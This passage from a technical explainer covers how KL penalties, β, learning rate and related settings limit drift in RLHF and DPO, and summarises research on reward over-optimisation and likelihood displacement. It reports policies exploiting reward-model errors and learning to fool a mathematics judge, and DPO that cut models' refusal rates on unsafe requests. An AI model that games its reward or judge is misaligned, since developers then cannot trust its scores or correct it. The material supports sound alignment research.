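Reversing the divergence also changes the optimum, and the reward no longer appears in an exponential. In the earlier example with three responses and faulty labels, the wrong answer C ended with a probability of 0.97 at β = 0.25, but it would end with 0.87 under the reversed divergence. A developer who switches between these penalties should therefore tune β again.

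### The over-optimisation law of 2022

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with human labels because tracking true quality throughout training takes a great many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against each one while tracking the gold score.

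The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score returns to its starting level at log d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the law gives:

| KL (nats) | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 25 | 54.6 | 100 |
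|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0 | −1.51 |

The peak is quite flat. Stopping at 4 nats loses 4% of the best possible gain, and stopping at 16 loses 10%. Whatever the values of a and b, the gain falls to zero when the KL reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up better as the policy drifted. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

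At any given divergence, runs with a KL penalty had the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty made runs level off sooner, much like stopping early, and widened the gap between the trained score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments but warned that its effect could depend heavily on the training settings.

They also picked the best of n sampled answers instead of training the policy, and found a different formula, d · (a − b · d). They fitted it on data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Sampling peaked at a much lower KL than reinforcement learning did, so the same KL can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

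This evidence is limited because the gold model is a learned scorer with the same architecture as the models trained on its labels. If they share errors, the experiment underestimates the problem. It also leaves out any difference between labels and what people want. The formula can't hold near zero drift, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Later experiments support the rise and fall more than the exact formula. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that was given the correct answer. The policy still learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty for PPO and another RLHF algorithm and plotted reward against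 KL. The two algorithms had nearly the same curves on both summaries and dialogue. This suggests that KL can be a fair scale for comparing similar algorithms, although the rewards came from the reward model, not an independent measure of quality.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL limit relies on the assumption that a policy close to the reference can't exploit the reward model much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of its size.

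Suppose the reference's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy answers as the reference does 99% of the time, and otherwise samples from the reference's answers that score above 1,000. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, but its divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats. With a cutoff of 1 million, changing one answer in 100,000 is enough for the same gain. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy is no better than the reference, even though its reward is much higher and it has barely drifted.

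The next table compares this with a light tail, where the probability of scoring above t is exp(−t), and shows two other measures of drift.

| Cutoff | Share of answers above it | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Reversed KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 100,000,000 |

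With a light tail, the same trick always takes about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit. The fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores suggests that real reward models don't meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is the condition that fails.

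Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences that the larger model would overrate also failed to find extreme scores. A policy that used the best of these sequences in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points, for 13 nats of drift. These results don't rule out heavy tails in other reward models, or extreme scores that the search missed.

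The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist near the reference, not that training will find them. In the example, the reference produces an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a billion samples, and RLHF can only reinforce answers that the policy generates. The risk is greater when smaller errors lead step by step towards the extreme ones.

### Reducing the reward model's errors

Bounding each answer's score removes the heavy tail. If every score lies between 0 and 10, changing 1% of the answers can add at most 0.1 to the average. The bound must apply to each answer, because capping only the average reward still allows a few extreme scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a bounded reward, the probability that a judge assigns to a verdict. It averages over the order of the options and adjusts the probabilities using a small labelled set. The bound limits how much one error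 can add to the reward, but a policy can still learn to produce many answers that the judge slightly overrates.

Another option is to train several reward models on different samples of the data and use the lowest score. If three models score an answer 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, the policy receives 0.5 rather than the average of 2.1. This helps with errors that differ between models. It doesn't help if all the labelers liked long answers, because every model will learn the same bias.

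Fresh labels can correct shared errors on new kinds of answer if the labelers judge those answers well. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by applying their law to k rounds, each with a new reward model and an equal share of the distance d. The final gold reward increases by b · d · log k. In the invented example, four rounds would raise it from 1.36 to 3.24 at the same total distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. It also leaves out the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise, which new rounds don't remove.

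Changing the divergence can help with heavy tails, depending on the one chosen. The reversed KL penalizes rare extreme answers even less than the usual KL does. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's answers minus one, penalizes them far more. In the example, any policy that gains 10 points must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 133, because the reference's scores have a variance of 0.75. However, the chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate for long answers. A log-ratio of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of 22,000, so a few samples can dominate the average.

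Ackermann and colleagues propose steering the policy towards answers on which the reward model is more likely to be right. A high score is probably an error if nearly identical answers score badly, as when a wrong answer scores well only in one particular format. Their method therefore penalises the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, which favours solutions whose reward changes little when the parameters change. In their experiments, this did better than a KL penalty on summaries judged by a GPT model and stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the mathematics judge. They also found that resetting the reference during training led to solutions with smaller gradients and more accurate rewards, an argument for resets that the earlier comparison of reference policies didn't include. The theory behind the method assumes continuous outputs rather than text,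 and it doesn't cover a reward model that is wrong in the same way over a wide range of answers.

### Why training on checkable rewards often drops the penalty

When a program can check the answer, a high reward usually means the answer is right, even if the text is unusual. A KL penalty then mainly slows learning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work, including Olmo 3, has dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards for this reason and because it has no clear benefit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* likewise reports that using a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics.

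Other developers keep only a very small KL penalty. *Euston* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to label mathematical statements as true or false, with one point for a correct label and a KL coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, 100 nats of drift reduce the reward by only a tenth of a point. Training doesn't use a judge, so the policy can't earn reward by flattering one. *Euston* notes that with such a loose limit, it is essential to test the model's general abilities after training.

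Checkable rewards don't measure everything a user cares about. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the RL stage of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 updates, its score on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, fell from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 after 750 updates and 69.1 after 2,300. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 over the extended run, so drift didn't make everything else worse. Without a matching run that used a penalty on drift, it is unclear whether one would have prevented the drop in the chat score, or how much it would have reduced the other gains.

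A penalty can also keep training stable even when the reward is correct. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The models were small and trained from scratch, and the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the samples, not from an SFT model. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty towards the starting model also stabilised training when the samples came from a policy several updates old.

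The main reason for dropping the penalty doesn't apply to learned preferences. A reward model or AI judge can give a bad answer a high score, especially if the answer is unfamiliar. The risk may be greater when the judge changes along with the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that in DeepSeek-V4 the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by a rubric.

Gao and colleagues show that RLHF can work without an explicit KL penalty, but they could see when the gold score peaked. A developer who wants to do the same needs to have people compare checkpoints regularly, and must be willing to stop while the reward model's score is still rising. The penalty can also differ between tasks in a single run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a run that uses rule-based rewards for reasoning, a rubric-based reward model for general requests, and a KL strength that varies by domain.

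## Limiting drift in DPO

RLHF can penalize drift on the answers the policy generates. DPO's loss contains the same coefficient β, but it uses log-ratios only for the responses in the preference pairs, so β doesn't set a limit on the KL divergence.

### What β controls

For each pair, let the gap be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. DPO models the probability of the preference as σ(β · gap), so the gap needed to express a preference of probability p is

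gap = (1/β) · log [p / (1 − p)]

A preference of 90% takes a gap of 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01.

If judges compared the same two responses many times and preferred one in 90% of cases, the loss would be lowest at the gap that corresponds to a 90% preference. Most datasets have only one label per pair, however, so the observed preference is 100%. Widening the gap then lowers the loss at any value of β.

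β does affect how quickly the pressure on a pair weakens. The weight of a pair in the update is proportional to σ(−β · gap). By the time the gap reaches 22 nats, the weight relative to β has fallen to 20% of its starting value at β = 0.1, but only to 89% at β = 0.01.

Policies with the same gap can still have very different KL divergences from the reference. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B a probability of 0.1% each. One policy lowers B's log-probability by 22 nats and changes almost nothing else. Another raises A's probability to nearly 1 and lowers B's log-probability by 15 nats. Both have a gap of 22 nats and the same loss on this pair, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.001 nats and the second 6.9 nats.

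The loss can also let the policy favour a response that isn't in the pairs, as an earlier section showed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) find the same problem when labels conflict, and changing β doesn't remove it.

### Dividing by length changes the scale of β

Some versions of DPO average the log-ratio over a response's tokens instead of adding it up. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, use this length-normalised form to reduce length bias:

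L = − log σ( (β / n_c) · log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − (β / n_r) · log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Here n_c and n_r are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. In ordinary DPO, raising the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats adds 20 nats to a 400-token response but only 5 to a 100-token one, so training can easily widen the gap when the chosen response is longer. After dividing by length, both shifts become 0.05 nats per token.

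The division also changes what β means. If both responses have the same length, a preference of 90% at β = 5 corresponds to these gaps:

| Tokens per response | Total gap (nats) | β that gives the same gap in ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 88 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 439 | 0.005 |

The gap is 0.44 nats per token in every row, so longer answers can drift further in total. For any answer of more than 50 tokens, a β of 5 limits drift less than the common value of 0.1, even though it is 50 times as large.

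Developers should therefore check the formula before copying a value of β. In their delta-learning experiments on chosen-response quality, Geng and colleagues tried β values of 5 and 10. In ordinary DPO with β = 5, a total gap of just 0.44 nats would correspond to a 90% preference, so these values are probably for a length-normalised loss.

### Over-optimisation in the 2024 experiments

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies can still get worse as training continues. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. A GPT-4 model compared the summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out prompts.

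With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a loose limit did best after about a quarter of the dataset, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. At 128 pairs per update, a quarter of the dataset is about 180 updates, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same β and began to over-optimise almost immediately. A β chosen on a small pilot model may therefore be wrong for the full-sized model.

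The relation that Gao and colleagues found for RLHF also fitted the DPO win rates, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for any particular curve. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the exact peak of any one run is uncertain. This general pattern appeared in many runs, and again in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on dialogue.

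Training metrics did not show which model was best. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, had little or no relation to win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Training loss was no more useful, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss may well come after the win rate has peaked.

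A tight KL limit didn't prevent length bias either. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted its log-ratio of policy to reference probability. Length was a better predictor in weaker models and in runs with a smaller KL budget. They suggest that models rely more on simple features when their capacity or KL budget is limited. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the relation between KL and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation.

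### What β and a likelihood term did in the 2026 sweeps

Leng and colleagues provide much more recent evidence on β. They started from the SFT version of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For each prompt, a reward model selected eight better and eight worse responses from a pool written by 16 models. They trained for one pass over the data (1,139 updates) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

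They compared DPO on one random pair per prompt with four losses that use the whole group:

- Margin compares the average implicit reward of the better responses with that of the worse ones.
- MPO raises the better responses' share of a total computed over all 16.
- All-Pairs averages the DPO loss over all 64 combinations of a better and a worse response.
- Softmax compares each better response with all the worse ones, giving the most weight to those with high implicit rewards.

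Most runs also included a likelihood term, the SFT loss averaged over the tokens of the better responses. The table gives the Olmo model's average score over 15 benchmarks at the last update. The SFT model scored 39.0.

| Loss | β = 2, no likelihood term | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair | 45.6 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Margin | 2.1 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
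| MPO | 4.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| All-Pairs | 11.3 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| Softmax | 8.8 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 |

Without the likelihood term, training collapsed with every group loss. The Margin run still scored 42.2 after 200 updates, but by the end it scored zero on 13 of the 15 benchmarks. The other two test whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. Broken text can satisfy some of these instructions by accident, such as an instruction not to use commas.

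DPO on single pairs held up better on Olmo but wasn't safe in general. On Gemma, it finished at 24.1 without the likelihood term, below the SFT model's 27.9, and at 31.3 with the term. The term also raised DPO's best average from 43.5 to 45.7 when a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters trained on its own mathematics answers.

Leng and colleagues found that the chosen responses' implicit reward fell sharply without the likelihood term (likelihood displacement, which the next section covers) and that adding the term largely prevented this. In the offline comparison, however, they trained without the term only at β = 2, so their results don't show whether a higher β would also have prevented the drop.

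The best β depended on the loss. Lower values worked better for single-pair DPO on Olmo, while higher values worked better for Margin. On Gemma, the final score of single-pair DPO varied by only about 1.5 points across the four values of β.

The likelihood term may explain why a high β did so little for single-pair DPO on Olmo. At β = 15, a gap of 0.15 nats per token is enough for a 90% preference, compared with 1.1 nats at β = 2. Once the preference part of the loss weakens, the likelihood term dominates and training resembles SFT on the better responses. That kind of SFT ended at 42.5, close to DPO's 43.0 at β = 15.

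Scores also changed unevenly across benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Between β = 2 and β = 5, single-pair DPO's average score fell by 2.0 points. About two thirds of that drop came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, where the score fell from 71.6 to 51.3.

A likelihood term limits how far the chosen responses' probability can fall, but it pulls the policy towards those responses rather than towards the reference. This is harmful if the chosen responses are poor examples for the model. When Ettinger and colleagues ran further SFT on the chosen responses for Olmo 3 Think, the average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 72.9. A short SFT run on the chosen responses can therefore show whether the term is likely to help.

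### Learning rate

The learning rate limits drift more directly than β because it sets the size of each update, and halving it roughly halves every step. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant barely changes the step. Lowering β therefore mainly delays the point at which a pair's gradient starts to shrink.

Published learning rates vary widely. *OLMo* (2024) used 5 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 0.1 and three passes over the data. For the next generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tested rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and found that 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. It reports that these models needed much higher rates than those in an existing recipe for Llama 3.1. Geng and colleagues searched between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The highest of these rates is 50 times the lowest, so a rate from another model is only a starting point.

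A full sweep is expensive because every candidate needs its own run. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, propose a cheaper search that trains only the last of the model's transformer blocks, the layers through which text passes in turn. The best rate for that block then predicts the best rate for the full model:

- If the program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, divide the rate by the number of blocks.
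- If it updates 16-bit weights directly, divide by the square root of the number of blocks.

For a model with 32 blocks and a best last-block rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the full-model rate would be 10⁻⁶ in the first case and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method cuts the computation for a 16-run sweep by a factor of about eight.

The rules differ because 16-bit weights can't represent very small updates, so rounding removes them. Halving the learning rate shrinks each update and also causes rounding to remove more of them, which can cut the loss reduction per step to about a quarter of what it was.

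However, Chen and colleagues define the best learning rate as the one that gives the lowest training loss. The Pythia experiments showed that training loss is a poor guide to quality in DPO. The method can narrow the range to search, but the developer still has to compare the resulting models' answers.

### Number of pairs and stopping point

The policy can drift further with every additional batch. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think for one pass over the pairs and varied the learning rate and dataset size. They considered dataset size important because early stopping had proved important for good results. They chose candidates by benchmark scores, then inspected the answers by hand.

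Many programs lower the learning rate linearly to zero over a run. With this schedule, stopping a full run halfway usually causes more drift than a complete run on half the pairs. The stopped run ends at half its starting rate, while the complete run goes all the way to zero. Ignoring warm-up, the stopped run's learning rates add up to 50% more over its updates. To compare dataset sizes fairly, the developer needs to run a complete schedule for each.

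The best stopping point also depends on the loss and the pairs. In the Gemma sweep by Leng and colleagues, the model trained with the Softmax loss at β = 5 scored 32.8 after 200 updates but fell to 28.2 by the end, losing nearly all its gain over the SFT model. On Olmo, DPO with random pairs was still near its best after 1,100 updates. With pairs made of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, the selected checkpoint came after 500 updates, though it scored only 0.3 points higher than the last one.

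These figures probably overstate the benefit of early stopping, because Leng and colleagues selected checkpoints by their mathematics scores and included the same tests in the reported average. A developer should choose the stopping point on one set of prompts and measure the result on another.

Using fewer pairs can also limit the unintended behaviors a model learns, such as the sycophancy that grew with the number of Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. This is a reason to stop adding pairs once quality has levelled off, though it doesn't mean small datasets are better in general.

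### Choice of reference

If the reference is the SFT model that training starts from, the preference part of the loss should begin at 0.69. A clearly different value suggests a mistake, such as using a different checkpoint or prompt format for the reference.

Using a model other than the starting policy as the reference changes what the policy has to learn. The gap in DPO's loss is the policy's log-probability margin for the chosen response over the rejected one, minus the reference's margin, so the policy has to learn the reference's margin as well as the gap. Suppose the margin is 30 nats for a stronger model and 5 nats for the starting policy. With the stronger model as the reference, the initial gap is −25 nats and the loss at β = 0.1 is 2.58. The policy must raise its margin by 25 nats to match the reference on this pair, and by another 22 to express a 90% preference.

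Using a stronger model as the reference may help if its relative probabilities are a good guide, but it allows more drift from the SFT model. It also doesn't make the policy copy the stronger model in general, because the loss uses that model's probabilities only for responses in the pairs. The SFT model is therefore the safer default. Moving the reference between rounds also lets drift accumulate, as described earlier.

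Some methods, such as SimPO and ORPO, drop the reference model. SimPO compares the policy's own log-probabilities, averaged over tokens, while ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. SimPO's averaging matters because a response's total log-probability depends on its length. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 400-token chosen response totals −200 and a 100-token rejected response totals −50. Without averaging or a reference model, training would have to overcome a difference of 150 nats that comes only from length.

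Methods that train without a reference model save memory and computation, but their loss doesn't measure drift from the SFT model. The developer has to control drift through the learning rate, the data and the stopping point, and can still load the SFT model during evaluation to measure the KL divergence from it.

### Bounding the gap with IPO

IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues tested, the loss is

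L_IPO = (β · gap − 1)²

The target gap is 1/β, and the loss rises again if the gap grows beyond it. If repeated labels prefer one response with probability p, the average loss is lowest at a gap of (2p − 1)/β. At β = 0.1, the two losses have these optima:

| Observed preference | DPO gap (nats) | IPO gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 8 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

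IPO is therefore much less sensitive to the difference between a strong preference and a unanimous one. In the Pythia experiments, it generally reached a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β and seemed less prone to over-optimisation. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

SLiC also stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches 1/β, but unlike IPO it doesn't penalise gaps beyond that point. It performed much like DPO, which suggests that penalising an excessive gap may matter more than ending the reward for widening it, though the experiment didn't isolate this difference.

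IPO still bounds only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probability ratios. Training can reach the target gap by lowering the log-probability of a rare rejected answer by 10 nats or by making a rare chosen answer dominant, and these changes produce very different KL divergences from the reference model. IPO therefore needs the same checks on generated answers as DPO.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

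Another option is to change the divergence from which DPO derives its implicit reward. Chi-squared preference optimisation adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. For a prompt, the policy maximises

Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · [z · log z + z²/2]

The first part of the bracket gives the KL divergence, and the second gives half the chi-squared divergence plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that probabilities add up to one, gives

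r(x, y) = β · (z + log z) + a term that is the same for every response

That last term cancels when the rewards of the two responses in a pair are subtracted, as it does in DPO. The new loss therefore uses β · (z + log z) as the implicit reward, where DPO uses β · log z.

The additional z gives large increases in probability much more weight. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. Ordinary DPO then reaches a 90% preference only when the chosen response is about 3.5 billion times as likely as under the reference model. With the added penalty, about 20 times is enough, so the pressure to concentrate probability on that response weakens far sooner.

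The penalty does much less to stop the policy from suppressing the rejected response. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, the rejected response's log-probability still has to fall by about 21 nats, compared with 22 in ordinary DPO. The loss still leaves out responses that never appear in the pairs.

The ratio z can become extremely large for long responses. If a rejected response becomes much more likely, its gradient can be enormous, so an implementation has to limit extreme values. Near the reference, z + log z also changes twice as fast as log z, so β = 0.1 initially behaves like β = 0.2 in ordinary DPO.

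### An order for tuning

These settings interact, but a developer doesn't need to test every combination. The following order starts with choices that change the meaning of the others:

1. Choose ordinary or length-normalised DPO, and use the starting SFT model as the reference. Convert β into a gap in nats for responses of typical length, and check that the preference loss starts at 0.69.
2. Sweep the learning rate with a moderate β and a modest number of pairs. Save checkpoints, and compare their answers as well as their KL divergence from the SFT model.
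3. Keep the best learning rate and increase the number of pairs, completing the learning-rate schedule each time. Stop when more pairs no longer improve the answers.
4. Try a higher and a lower β, about a factor of three apart. If one of them clearly wins, repeat the runs with neighbouring learning rates, because a different β can change the best rate.
5. If quality still peaks early and then falls, try a likelihood term, provided that SFT on the chosen responses doesn't make the model worse. IPO and a chi-squared penalty are alternatives, but β needs tuning again after either change.

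A full grid over five learning rates, three dataset sizes and three values of β takes 45 runs. Tuning them one at a time takes nine, plus any repeats in step 4, because each sweep after the first can reuse the best run from the previous one.

It helps to plot quality against measured KL at each step. A new setting that gives better answers at the same KL has improved the direction of training. If the results fall on the same curve as before, the setting has only changed how far the policy moved, and a different stopping point would probably have had the same effect.

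## When training raises the probability of responses outside the pair

DPO compares the chosen response only with the rejected one. Both can lose probability while the gap between them widens, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' probability.

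### Harmless and harmful displacement

Suppose a model has three answers to the question about the 9:40 train. A is the direct answer and B the padded one, and the pair marks A as chosen. C isn't in the pair. Training could end in either of these ways:

| Answer | Before | A gains | C gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| B (rejected) | 40% | 4% | 1% |
| C (not in the pair) | 20% | 16% | 79% |

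In both outcomes, A ends up 20 times as likely as B, a gap of 3.0 nats. Both have a DPO loss of 0.55 at β = 0.1, so you can't tell them apart from the loss.

Whether the result in the last column is a problem depends on C. If C is "Set off at 9:10 at the latest", the displacement is harmless, because C is as good as A. If C is "Leave by 9:20", about four users in five will miss their train. Razin and colleagues call the first case benign and the second catastrophic.

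### Training "No" over "Never"

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues asked models to say in one word whether they would make a given statement. After SFT on such answers, they ran DPO for 100 updates on one prompt with one preference pair, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two updates, averaged over the runs with stable training.

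| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No (after a space) | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | none |

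The largest fall, in the last row, was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". The harmful cases came from pairs whose two words meant nearly the same thing.

The harm could also be temporary. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five updates, but after 25 updates the probability of a lower-case "no" had risen by 0.90. A developer who stopped this run very early would have kept a model that often gave the opposite answer.

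### Why similar responses cause displacement

To predict a token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. It also has a vector W_z for every token z, and the token's score is the product W_z · h. Training on a pair of one-word answers moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. Every other token's score then changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

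Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for denial and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). The denial they share cancels out, leaving only a push away from emphasis. Moving h by two units in this direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 80%, 8% and 12%, they end at 47%, 0.6% and 52%.

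Real vectors can be just as lopsided. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" measures 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. But these lengths don't predict how severe displacement will be across models. In OLMo-1B they are 1.62 and 2.26, yet "No" lost far more probability there than in Gemma-2B.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training can't lower the chosen word's probability in this setting by changing only the token vectors. Displacement requires a change in h, the hidden embedding that all the tokens share.

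### The CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden embedding for every token, so similarity has to take all of them into account. Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. The first product measures the overlap between the two responses. When it is large, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The second product is the chosen response's overlap with itself, which represents how much its own tokens raise its probability. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen response will lose probability.

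If the sums were H_c = (3, 1) and H_r = (4, 2), the score would be 14 − 10 = 4. If H_r were (1, −2) instead, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9, and the chosen response would probably become more likely. In the underlying theory, every product of two embeddings has its own coefficient. CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one, although only about 69% are positive in practice.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

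CHES also depends on response length. Almost all products of two hidden embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected response raises the score. Discarding high-scoring pairs would therefore leave mostly pairs with a longer chosen response and teach the model to write longer responses. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version for filtering.

### The refusal experiment

The most worrying result comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a preference model chose between them.

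Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contrasted one refusal with another. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. Yet after one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

Razin and colleagues then tried adding an SFT term on the chosen responses, replacing the pairs with refusals and non-refusals written by other models, or keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores. The two middle columns show the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability, in nats.

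| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on refusals over non-refusals from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering did better than the SFT term, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned the term's weight for the highest refusal rate. But the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability after filtering. The remaining pairs mostly contrasted a refusal with compliance, so that probability likely went to other refusals. A fall in chosen likelihood therefore doesn't by itself show that a run has gone wrong.

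The filtered dataset had fewer than 20 pairs, less than one batch. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. Razin and colleagues didn't test a random subset of the same size, so some of the benefit may come from training less. They also used the highest learning rate that gave stable training, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the rate in the original OLMo recipe, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

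### What later work adds

Later studies confirm that chosen responses often lose probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 works that report the effect. *ACPO* (2026) found the same effect in models that answer questions about images. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined.

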